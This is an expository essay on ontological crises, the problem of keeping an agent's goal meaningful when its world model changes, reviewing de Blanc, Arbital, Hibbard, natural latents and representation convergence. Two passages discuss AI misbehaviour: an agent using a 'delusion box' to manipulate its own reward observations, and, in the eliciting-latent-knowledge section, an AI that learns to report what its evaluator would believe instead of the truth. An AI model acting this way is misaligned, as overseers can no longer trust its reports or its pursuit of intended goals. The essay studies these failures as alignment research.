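A system can change the terms in which it models the world by learning, without any change of architecture. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The utility function still takes a list of moving atoms as input, but the new model doesn't provide one.

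De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The proof by Everitt and colleagues that realistic agents keep their goals does not cover this case. An agent could avoid the crisis by never replacing its ontology, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful.

### A goal about diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

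Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent's model stores each atom as a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics and replaces its model with one of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type-6 entries, so the count is zero for every possible future, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

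Arbital separates two kinds of ignorance that can cause this. With an unknown substrate, the programmers don't know what the world is ultimately made of, so they can't say exactly what a carbon atom is. With an unknown representation, they may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the agent's model. Even a complete physics would solve only the first problem. A neural network poses the second, because nobody wrote its representation by hand.

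The second problem is also likely to arise earlier. An agent might stop listing the atoms in a crystal and store only its shape, size and material, because that takes less memory. The agent has learned no new physics and the diamond is still there, but a program that counts type-6 entries will no longer find it.

A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and a discovery at one level might not change the others. Arbital suggests that if most updates are like this, or if the old model relates clearly to the new one, programmers might be able to keep the goal referring to the right things. The world model would then be improving in small checked steps.

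*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the common assumption that a rational agent's utility depends on the physical configuration of the universe. If a goal can be defined directly in terms of diamonds, the agent doesn't have to restate it whenever its theory of particles changes. The agent still has to recognise diamonds in its model, so this would help when the underlying physics is unknown, but not when the way the model represents diamonds is unknown.

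### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's own solution is to translate states of the new ontology, O₁, into the old ontology, O₀, where the utility function U gives each state a number. A translation map, φ, assigns to each state of O₁ either a state of O₀ or a probability distribution over such states. The agent can then evaluate a new state by applying U to its translation, and this composed function is written U∘φ. If φ translates a new state into two old states with equal probability, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

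To choose φ, de Blanc ignores the names of the states and looks only at how they behave. A table T₀ˣ gives the old model's probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action x, and A₀ gives the probability of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which translates from old to new and need not be an exact inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that comes closest to satisfying:

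φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ

φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁

A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The products work from right to left. In the first line, the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of action x, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The second line does the same in the other direction, and the last two require both models to predict the same observations for the agent. Together, these conditions mean that each model should be able to simulate the other. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one approximates the other less well. A program gradually adjusts both maps to reduce the total divergence.

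### A corridor with one more cell than expected

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. The agent can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the cells in the middle all look the same. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| New cell | Translation into old cells |
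|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (probability 0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so in the old model the fourth cell is worth 1 and the others 0. After translation, the fifth cell is worth 1 and the others 0, which preserves the goal.

A goal of standing in the second cell carries over less well. In the new model, the second cell is still worth 1, but the third is now worth 0.503. An agent that can choose freely will still go to the second cell. But if it must choose between a certainty of reaching the third cell and a 40% chance of reaching the second, with a 60% chance of getting nothing, it will choose the third.

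Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers meant. If they wanted the agent one step from the left end, the third cell should be worth nothing. If they wanted it a third of the way along the corridor, that point now lies between the second and third cells, so giving both some value is reasonable. When there were four cells, both descriptions fit the second cell, so the designers never had to choose. "The right end" is similarly ambiguous because it was also the cell three steps from the left end, which is now the fourth. De Blanc's method selects the fifth because the agent can see when it has reached the end.

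The two models match less well than the table suggests. The old model simulates the new one poorly, even though they differ by only one cell. Suppose the agent is in the third of the five cells and moves right. The new model predicts that it will be in the fourth cell. Now suppose we use de Blanc's published maps to translate the agent's position into the old model, move right there, and translate back. The prediction becomes a 50% chance that the agent is at the right end, 36% that it is in the fourth cell and 14% that it hasn't moved.

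One of De Blanc's requirements is that φ should match every state with its counterpart if the two models are isomorphic (have exactly the same structure), and should nearly do so if they are nearly isomorphic. This condition covers small steps and doesn't specify what φ should do when the models differ greatly. De Blanc expects successive models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but a classical and a quantum model can predict the same thermometer reading while having almost no parts in common. The program would still return the best map it could find between them, even if that map was bad.

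De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also doesn't scale. A model with only 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, so a map between two such models would have about a trillion entries.

### Do small translations add up?

If translation works best between similar ontologies, an agent might reach a very different one through a series of small changes, translating its goal each time. But errors could build up along the way, as they do in the corridor example. Suppose the agent adopts the five-cell model, translates its goal, and then receives evidence that makes it return to four cells. If it translates the goal back with φ⁻¹, the value of the second cell falls from 1 to 0.851 and the value of the third rises from 0 to 0.142. After ten such round trips, the values are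 about 0.47 and 0.45, so the agent hardly cares which of the two cells it stands in. By contrast, the goal of standing at the right end barely changes.

The agent's goal has drifted even though its reasoning has no fault. The agent can easily fix this here by storing its original utility function and reusing it whenever it returns to the four-cell model. The problem is harder when the ontology keeps moving further from the original. The agent could fit a new map directly between its latest ontology and the original, but the two may be too different for the method to work. So it must choose between translating through a series of good steps, which may let the goal drift, and translating directly, which may give a poor result.

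Research on causal models, which predict the effects of interventions, puts a limit on the drift. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes a measure of error under which two translations with errors e and e′ combine into one with an error of at most e + e′. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar limit for chains that run from detailed models to coarser ones, if the interventions considered at each level are compatible. The total error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. But if error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit for a hundred translations with an error of 0.01 each is 1, which guarantees nothing because no error can be larger.

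These measures also can't distinguish a loss of meaning from a correction. When the agent learns that the corridor has five cells, it learns that walking from one end to the other takes four moves, not the three its old model predicted. Any translation between the models will show some error because their predictions differ, even though the new prediction is right.

Some translations have no error. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that recovers one ontology's description of a situation exactly from another's. For example, if one ontology counts carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 atoms separately, adding the three counts gives the number of carbon atoms in an ontology that doesn't distinguish them. An agent can chain any number of exact translations without drift.

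However, counting only carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms would give the same total for every sample without carbon-14. If the agent has met only such samples, both translations are exact for all of them, but they disagree about whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. The old theory may not settle this. If it identified carbon by both the bonds it forms and its weight, the two tests conflict for carbon-14, which bonds like carbon but weighs about as much as ordinary nitrogen.

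According to Arbital, deciding such a case is a judgment about what is valuable, which learning more physics can't settle. The agent could avoid the judgment by making all its diamonds from carbon-12. This would barely reduce the number it could make, because carbon-14 is extremely rare. The same approach would work for any goal whose doubtful cases are easy to avoid, but it would not help someone who values persons and wonders whether chimpanzees count, because chimpanzees already exist and any policy affects them.

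### Tying the goal to observations

A goal seems more likely to survive a change of world model if it is defined in terms of the agent's observations, because these stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable explanation of its observations and tries to maximise a reward signal that arrives through its sensors. The definition of its goal stays the same however often its world model is replaced.

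De Blanc objects that designers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) recounts how Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made this argument with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.8 if it does its job. If P is its probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). The agent will therefore prefer the box once P exceeds about 83%, and it can explore until it is that confident. Similarly, an agent that wanted its camera to show diamonds could be satisfied with pictures of diamonds.

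A new kind of sensor would also bring back the translation problem, this time for percepts.

### Searching the learned model for a pattern

Hibbard instead defines the goal by a description. The agent first learns a model from its actions and observations, then finds a structure in the model that matches the description and computes utility from that structure. The designers don't need to know in advance how the model will represent the things they care about.

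In his first example, the environment has three on-off variables. The agent normally observes two of them, and it earns a utility of 1 whenever its own signal matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Apart from occasional random disturbances, the observations repeat every seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to produce a seven-step cycle, so the simplest model that fits includes a third variable, and the description matches only that one. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the third variable and score only 0.5 by guessing. It therefore leaves them alone, which answers the objection to goals defined by percepts, at least in this simple case.

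Arbital considers a similar approach to diamonds. Programmers could describe a carbon atom as something that has six parts of each of three kinds and bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. A program would search for that pattern again each time the agent updated its model.

The main weakness is that a description may match several structures or none. If Hibbard's agent later discovered a second variable that it couldn't observe, the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" could refer to either one. Even the description of carbon assumes an ontology of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Hibbard accepts that an agent whose description matches nothing may fail, or may have to keep learning until it finds a match, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write sufficiently flexible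 descriptions.

He also notes that the matches may change as the agent continues to learn. The goal could then refer to something different even though its text stays the same. Hibbard's proof about self-modification does not rule this out. To detect it, a checker would have to compare the structures that the description matched before and after each update.

### Keeping the old ontology as the evaluator

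An agent could also keep using its old ontology to judge outcomes. Arbital examines an extreme version called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, so it can always count the carbon atoms bonded to four others.

When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, because it believes the diamonds in our world are only simulated. Arbital does not predict what such an agent would do.

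Letting the agent believe in quantum physics is not enough to fix this. Suppose it gives quantum physics a probability of 99.9999%, but its utility function assigns the same value to every quantum future. Its actions then make no difference to its utility in any of those futures, so it chooses them entirely by their effects in the remaining one-in-a-million case. An agent whose goal has lost its meaning in every likely model may therefore keep pursuing that goal as it applies in a very unlikely one. Arbital points out that this agent and AIXI-atomic would behave identically.

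In a more sensible version, the agent plans with its new model and converts the expected results into the old model's terms before judging them. This avoids the imaginary computer, but the agent still has to find a translation map to do the conversion. The evaluator also can't use any distinction that the old terms don't express.

### Rescuing what the goal was about

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function* (Arbital, 2016) proposes that if something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, the agent should by default value those parts, in that arrangement, as it valued the whole. Yudkowsky imagines people who care about warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They have only learned what heat is made of, so they needn't despair that it doesn't really exist. The claim that warmth is worthless unless it is a basic feature of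 the universe is a judgment about value, and they are free to reject it.

The rule is harder to apply when the old concept covered several things. If these people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with the heat of a fire, they could value both physical causes separately or decide that only one of them had ever mattered.

Sometimes people should go back further than their explicit goal, to what they valued before they adopted it. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that they valued caloric. If they then learned that there was no such fluid, Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to drop the theory and return to their earlier feeling for warmth than to value the most similar thing that does exist, perhaps electricity. A method like de Blanc's might favor electricity if it behaved more like the imagined fluid, because the method translates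 the explicit goal and has no information about why anyone adopted it.

Yudkowsky's proposal requires the agent to have some source for its goal that it can go back to. A person who gives up a theory of value still has the feelings that led to it, but the agents in de Blanc's model have only a utility function. Their programmers' intentions could serve as the source, if the agents knew how to consult them. According to Arbital, the same problem may then arise in identifying the programmers, since an agent that had defined them in terms of carbon atoms might be unable to find them in a universe of quantum fields.

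An unsigned comment on Arbital's article replies that the whole difficulty comes from writing definitions by hand. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same process to relearn it under a new theory. This answer works well for familiar cases and suits modern AI systems, whose concepts nobody writes by hand. But experience that never included carbon-14 can't determine whether the isotope counts as carbon, however the agent learned the word.

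Yudkowsky also concedes that consistency alone does not require a rescue. Someone who is confused about heat could become a person who values the motion of particles or one who no longer cares about warmth, and neither would have a reason to change. He argues only that the first outcome should appeal more to someone who is still undecided. This is a serious gap for a system that is supposed to preserve its goals, because a checker that tested only whether the new goal was coherent and whether the agent endorsed it would accept both outcomes.

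### Is there a right translation?

People revise their picture of the world and mostly keep their values, which might suggest that a right translation usually exists. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to. After she loses her faith, she may continue because she believes in decency or the common good, in which case her goal has survived but her reason for it has changed.

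Losing faith is a fairly mild change of ontology, though. It removes God from her world model but leaves the poor, food, money and everything else she needs to describe her goal. A description of the world as particles and fields removes much more, because it contains no entries for persons, pain or poverty.

People don't seem to have translated their values into that description either. In daily life they still divide the world into themselves, other people and things, and they use physics when they want to build a bridge or treat a disease. This is close to keeping the old ontology as the evaluator. It works because the everyday categories still refer to the same things in nearly every situation, so nobody has to decide which arrangements of particles are in pain. It would be little help to someone with an exact copy, because a selfish person cares specially about the one person called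 "me", and two people would now fit that description. Salib's paper-clip maker, whose copy competes with it for metal, has the same problem.

People already disagree about how to apply a category to something that has only some of its usual features. Arbital gives the example of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no capacity for recursive language. Even if scientists agreed on every fact about those brains, people could still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter, because the old idea of a person was formed around whole human minds, and nobody had specified which parts were essential.

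Pärnpuu argues that the ontology problem is several problems that need different solutions. In the easiest cases, the old concept reduces to the new ones, as heat does to the motion of particles, and there is a correct or nearly correct translation. In the hardest, the two models are incommensurable, meaning they share no terms in which they could be compared. An agent may also have what he calls a warrantless goal, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. A program that always returned the closest match might send the agent to look for a cousin, when it should report that the goal can't be achieved.

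An agent would therefore need a way to tell when a translation was too poor to use. The mismatch that de Blanc's method is meant to reduce could serve as a warning, but it is a total for the whole model and may be misleading about a particular goal. In the corridor, the old model simulates the middle cells badly, yet the goal of standing at the right end survives. A goal could also be lost even if the rest of the model matched well. A more useful test would check whether the concept in the goal has a counterpart in the new model, which is what the theory of natural latents is meant to establish.

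## Which concepts can be carried from one world model to another?

A concept in an old world model may have no counterpart in a new one even if the two models make identical predictions. Consider two models of a coin that someone will flip many times. The first assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, its chance of landing heads, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The second has no bias in it. It treats each flip as a random draw from an urn that starts with one "heads" ball and one "tails" ball, and after every draw the ball goes back with another of the same kind. After h heads in n flips, both models give the next flip the same probability of heads:

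(h + 1)/(n + 2)

The two models assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flips, so no number of flips could show which is right. Yet the coin's chance of heads is fixed in the first model and changes after every flip in the urn model. An agent that collects coins with a bias above 0.6 would find no fixed bias in the urn model to measure against that threshold.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that this kind of problem is general. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together. The linguist can make either translation fit everything the speakers say by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The choice would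 matter to an agent whose goal is to have as many gavagai as possible, because one rabbit has many parts.

### Concepts that science kept

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. One of his examples is the word "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Copernicus counted the Earth as a planet and excluded the Sun and the Moon, so his theory changed which objects were grouped together as well as correcting some facts about them.

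Kuhn made a similar argument about mass, which is constant in Newton's physics but interchangeable with energy in Einstein's. Defenders of theory reduction, the view that a new theory can explain an old one as a special case, reply that the two theories agree closely at ordinary speeds. At the Earth's orbital speed, an object's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by only about five parts in a billion. But at 87% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass. Relativistic mass and rest mass both match Newton's mass at low speeds, so an agent that wanted to gather as much mass as possible would have to choose which one to maximize, much as a goal about the second cell of de Blanc's corridor became ambiguous when the corridor grew.

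Temperature is the standard example of successful reduction. In a gas of single atoms, the average kinetic energy of an atom is 3/2 × k × T, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. With this equation, physicists can derive the older laws about heat and pressure from the motion of atoms. But the radiation inside a hot, empty oven has a temperature and contains no atoms, so temperature can't simply mean the average kinetic energy of atoms.

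Some concepts therefore carry over well, some split and some disappear. An agent about to replace its world model would benefit from knowing which of its concepts will survive.

### A condition that guarantees a translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to provide such a test in *Natural Latents*. They accept Quine's point but observe that translation usually works. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the likely meanings before they hear it.

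Their theorem concerns two agents that model the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's model also contains latent variables, which are unobserved quantities used to explain the observations. The theorem relies on two conditions.

Mediation means that a latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two observations. Once its value, N, is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂:

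P(X₁, X₂ | N) = P(X₁ | N) × P(X₂ | N)

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out the value of a concept, C:

C = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If N mediates and C is redundant, then N determines C. Once the value of N is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of C calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. C therefore has just one possible value for each value of N. So a new model whose latent variables mediate between the observations must contain enough information to work out C, whatever terms it uses.

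Conversely, a concept C that is certain to translate into every such model must be redundant. A new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. C translates into this model only if it can be worked out from X₁. Another model could use X₂ in the same way, so C must also be something that can be worked out from X₂.

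Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. If each agent's latent variables mediate, as they assume, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate. For an agent that wants to keep a goal, redundancy is the more important condition, because the argument requires mediation only in the new model. A natural latent contains all the information that the two observations share redundantly, so every redundant concept is a function of it.

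The coin example shows the difference between a concept that translates and one that doesn't. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the next 1,000. In the urn model, X₁ and X₂ are connected only through the contents of the urn after the first batch, so those contents mediate between them. The bias can be estimated from those contents only to within a percentage point or two, so the exact bias does not translate.

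The side that came up more often in the first batch is much easier to infer from the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, where one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem also covers approximate cases, and here it guarantees that any mediating variable leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

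### Temperature passes and a single atom fails

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the exact motions of all the atoms in two separate cubic millimetres of argon, in a container at a steady temperature. At ordinary pressure, each cubic millimetre contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. With so many atoms, the average kinetic energy in either region gives the temperature to within about five parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a degree at room temperature. Temperature is therefore redundant to a very good approximation.

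Temperature also mediates between the two regions. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the atoms in one region from those in the other, because countless collisions have scrambled the details of their motion. A later physics might replace atoms with something unfamiliar, but if it made the same predictions about the two regions and explained the connection between them, it would still have to contain the information needed to work out the temperature.

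Now suppose the agent wants one particular atom in the first region to move quickly. Nothing in the second region records that atom's speed, so the concept doesn't meet the redundancy condition. A new model could describe the connection between the regions perfectly using temperature alone and contain nothing about the atom. The goal might still survive if the new model tracked individual atoms for some other reason, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

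Some human concerns could fail in the same way. If a single sales record is the only evidence that a painting is the original and not a perfect copy, nobody can tell this from the painting, so the fact is not redundant between the painting and the record.

Sometimes no useful natural latent exists. Suppose two forecasters each predict rain half the time, and their predictions agree on 90% of days. An exactly redundant variable is one that can be worked out with certainty from either forecast alone. Because the forecasts disagree on 10% of days, the only such variable is a constant, which doesn't explain why they usually agree.

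Whether a concept can be carried over also depends on how the agent divides its observations. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good deal, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing two large batches of rolls. The old and new models must use the same division.

### Does the guarantee survive a large gain in capability?

The theorem sets no limit on how much the new model may differ internally from the old one. If an agent replaces its world model 100 times, the last model still determines a redundant concept from the first, provided that the two agree on the chosen observations and the last model's latent variables mediate. Because the theorem applies directly to the first and last models, translation errors don't build up with each replacement, whereas they did when de Blanc's agent switched back and forth between corridors. So for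 concepts like temperature, a design jump need not be worse than a series of small steps.

But the models must make the same predictions about the chosen observations, and a capability jump often consists of better predictions. For example, the new model might include a nearby lamp that keeps one region of the gas slightly warmer than the other. The old model's single temperature then becomes two, and an agent that wanted to keep "the temperature" at 20 degrees has to decide which one it meant.

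Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about anything outside the chosen pair of observations. They also prove that if a condition holds exactly under one set of predictions, it holds approximately under a similar set, with an error no larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets. A small improvement in prediction may therefore disturb the condition only slightly.

This limit can quickly become useless. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, larger language models reduced the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 nats per token. If the better model's predictions were exactly right, the two models would diverge by about 1.3 bits per token, or 130 bits over 100 tokens. A yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit, so a limit of 130 bits does not constrain it. The agent would have to choose simpler observations that both models already predict equally well.

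The guarantee also covers only cases to which the old model assigned nonzero probability. If an agent's old model gave zero probability to encountering carbon-14, the theorem does not determine whether the isotope counts as carbon.

Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The product of two primes determines both of them, for instance, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them with an ordinary computer if they are large enough. A neural network's activations could similarly determine whether a diamond is present without making the answer easy to extract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

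### Do trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to often use natural latents, because a natural latent is the least information that explains how observations are connected. A system with limited capacity has a reason to store that information and leave out the rest. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that neural networks converge on similar representations.

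*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this claim. It proposes that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

Huh and colleagues mainly tested images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. If two of those captions belong to images on the first list, the overlap is 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more closely. One explanation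 they offer is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

If they are right, a very capable system's concepts should change less when another very capable system replaces it. This is less reassuring for the early stages of self-improvement, because the weaker models in the comparison differed more from one another, and convergence among strong models doesn't show that a weak model's concepts survive in a strong one.

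Later studies have questioned how much the models share. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend towards greater overlap in better language models becomes much weaker with about a million pairs. It interprets an overlap of around 1% as coarse agreement rather than convergence, although that can still be far above chance in a set that large.

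Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that part of the drop comes from a change in what the test measures. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten closest to a picture of a beagle might be other dogs. Among a million, they might all be beagles on grass, so overlap between the models now depends on much finer details. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed roughly stable in the models they examined.

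Some similarity scores also rise with network size, even when the representations being compared are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another. When the number of samples is limited, wider networks get higher CKA scores. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 such pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

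Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the pairs so that captions no longer belong to their images. They find a threshold, t, that the shuffled data rarely exceed, and convert a score s above it to:

(s − t)/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.4, the correction reduces a score of 0.5 to about 0.17. Once corrected, CKA no longer grew much with model size, but the overlap between nearest neighbors remained. The same items were close together in different models, but the distances between them differed.

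*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by gradually tightening the test. It kept the same neighbors but gave each shared neighbor less credit if the two models placed it at different distances. A 10% difference in distance reduces the credit to 0.91 under a tolerant setting and to less than 0.0001 under a moderate one. As the test became stricter, both the agreement between models and its growth with model size weakened.

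You et al. also argue that models agree on large-scale structure. They connect all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that appear in both trees. But such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi et al. found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor test.

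Shi and colleagues, however, think it is too early to reject large-scale convergence. They attribute some of the effect of Gröger and colleagues' correction to using the best match among all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA scores still changed with language-model size in the original direction. The studies broadly support partial agreement between models about which items are close to which, but they don't settle whether models agree beyond that.

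Shared architecture may also explain some of the similarity between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) score of 0.864 for language models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The trained models' similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the later stages of reasoning.

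### What a similarity score leaves open

Even a high similarity score doesn't show that two models share a particular concept. Both might place chimpanzees close to gorillas and fairly close to humans, while only one counts chimpanzees as persons. A goal that refers to persons depends on where that category ends, which can't be determined from a list of nearest neighbors.

Michael and colleagues looked for the categories themselves. Their paper *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) compares ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with BERT, which is a Transformer. They trained a small classifier on each model's activations to decide whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place or date. They never gave it the types of entity, but it had to divide the phrases it accepted into groups of its own. They then compared the groups with human labels, using a score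 that is 1 when a group matches a label perfectly:

| Human label | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Percentage | 0.28 | 0.60 |

ELMo had a clear category for people, while BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities. Both models scored 0.50 when averaged over all the labels, so the overall score did not show this difference. The change of architecture may not be the cause. Michael and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their training data and tasks, and that BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

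BERT did encode the concept of a person. When Michael and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's activations using the human labels, it scored 0.87 across all types of entity, so the activations contained most of the information needed to separate the types. However, BERT's most prominent groups divided the entities differently. An agent that moved from ELMo to BERT could probably recover its old category from labelled examples, but it might lose the category if it looked only for the nearest group.

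Similarity may also reflect which words appear together rather than what they mean. "Doctor" and "hospital", for example, often occur in the same texts, but a goal about doctors differs from one about hospitals. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts formed clear clusters in three of four models, while true synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one.

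*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection on philosophical grounds. It argues that a similarity measure can't establish what a representation is about without a test of how the system uses it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but accepts that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

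Most of the evidence also comes from models of still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. An agent's goal would depend on a model of that kind, because the agent has to predict which action will bring about the outcome it wants.

### Asking a model that knows more than its questioner

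BERT's labelled examples came from people who could easily recognise a person or a date. The method is less reliable when the new model contains information that the labellers can't check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief replaces the diamond with a picture in front of the camera, the AI may have detected the swap while its owners still see a diamond on the screen. The problem is to train the AI to report the information it has, even when its owners can't check the answer.

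An agent that upgrades its world model faces the same difficulty. It could train the new model to answer questions in the old model's terms, using the old model's judgments as feedback. But whenever the old model judges correctly, "Is the diamond there?" and "Would the old model believe that the diamond is there?" have the same answer, so feedback from those cases can't distinguish the two concepts. Both concepts might also be redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, in which case knowing that a translation exists wouldn't show which one the new model had learned to report.

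Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI learns to say whether computer programs are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. If the engineer judges every training program correctly, an honest AI, which reports its own best guess, can get a perfect score. So can an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say. If the two later see a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI reports the fault and the simulator says the program is correct.

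By the theorem, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce the simulator if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. The proof is that rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator lead to the same best behavior throughout training, so training favors neither.

Imperfect feedback makes the problem worse. If the engineer regularly overlooks one kind of fault, an AI can learn to predict the oversight and will score higher by repeating the engineer's mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that performs optimally under such feedback must be a simulator.

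The main result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest AI, but it doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely. In practice, training may favor one over the other. It might usually produce honest reporting if that is simpler to learn than a detailed model of the engineer, though the opposite could also be true. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

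Friedl and colleagues also make the developers' task easier by assuming that the AI and its developers model the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They therefore show that the problem remains even without an ontological crisis. If the new model has no variable that matches the question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

Small steps might reduce the danger without removing it. If each version of a system evaluates the next, the evaluator is only slightly less capable than the model it evaluates, so it may misjudge fewer cases. But one such case outside the training data is enough for the theorem to apply. A version that had learned to simulate its evaluator would also be a poor evaluator of its successor, because it would pass on its own evaluator's mistakes as if they were the truth.

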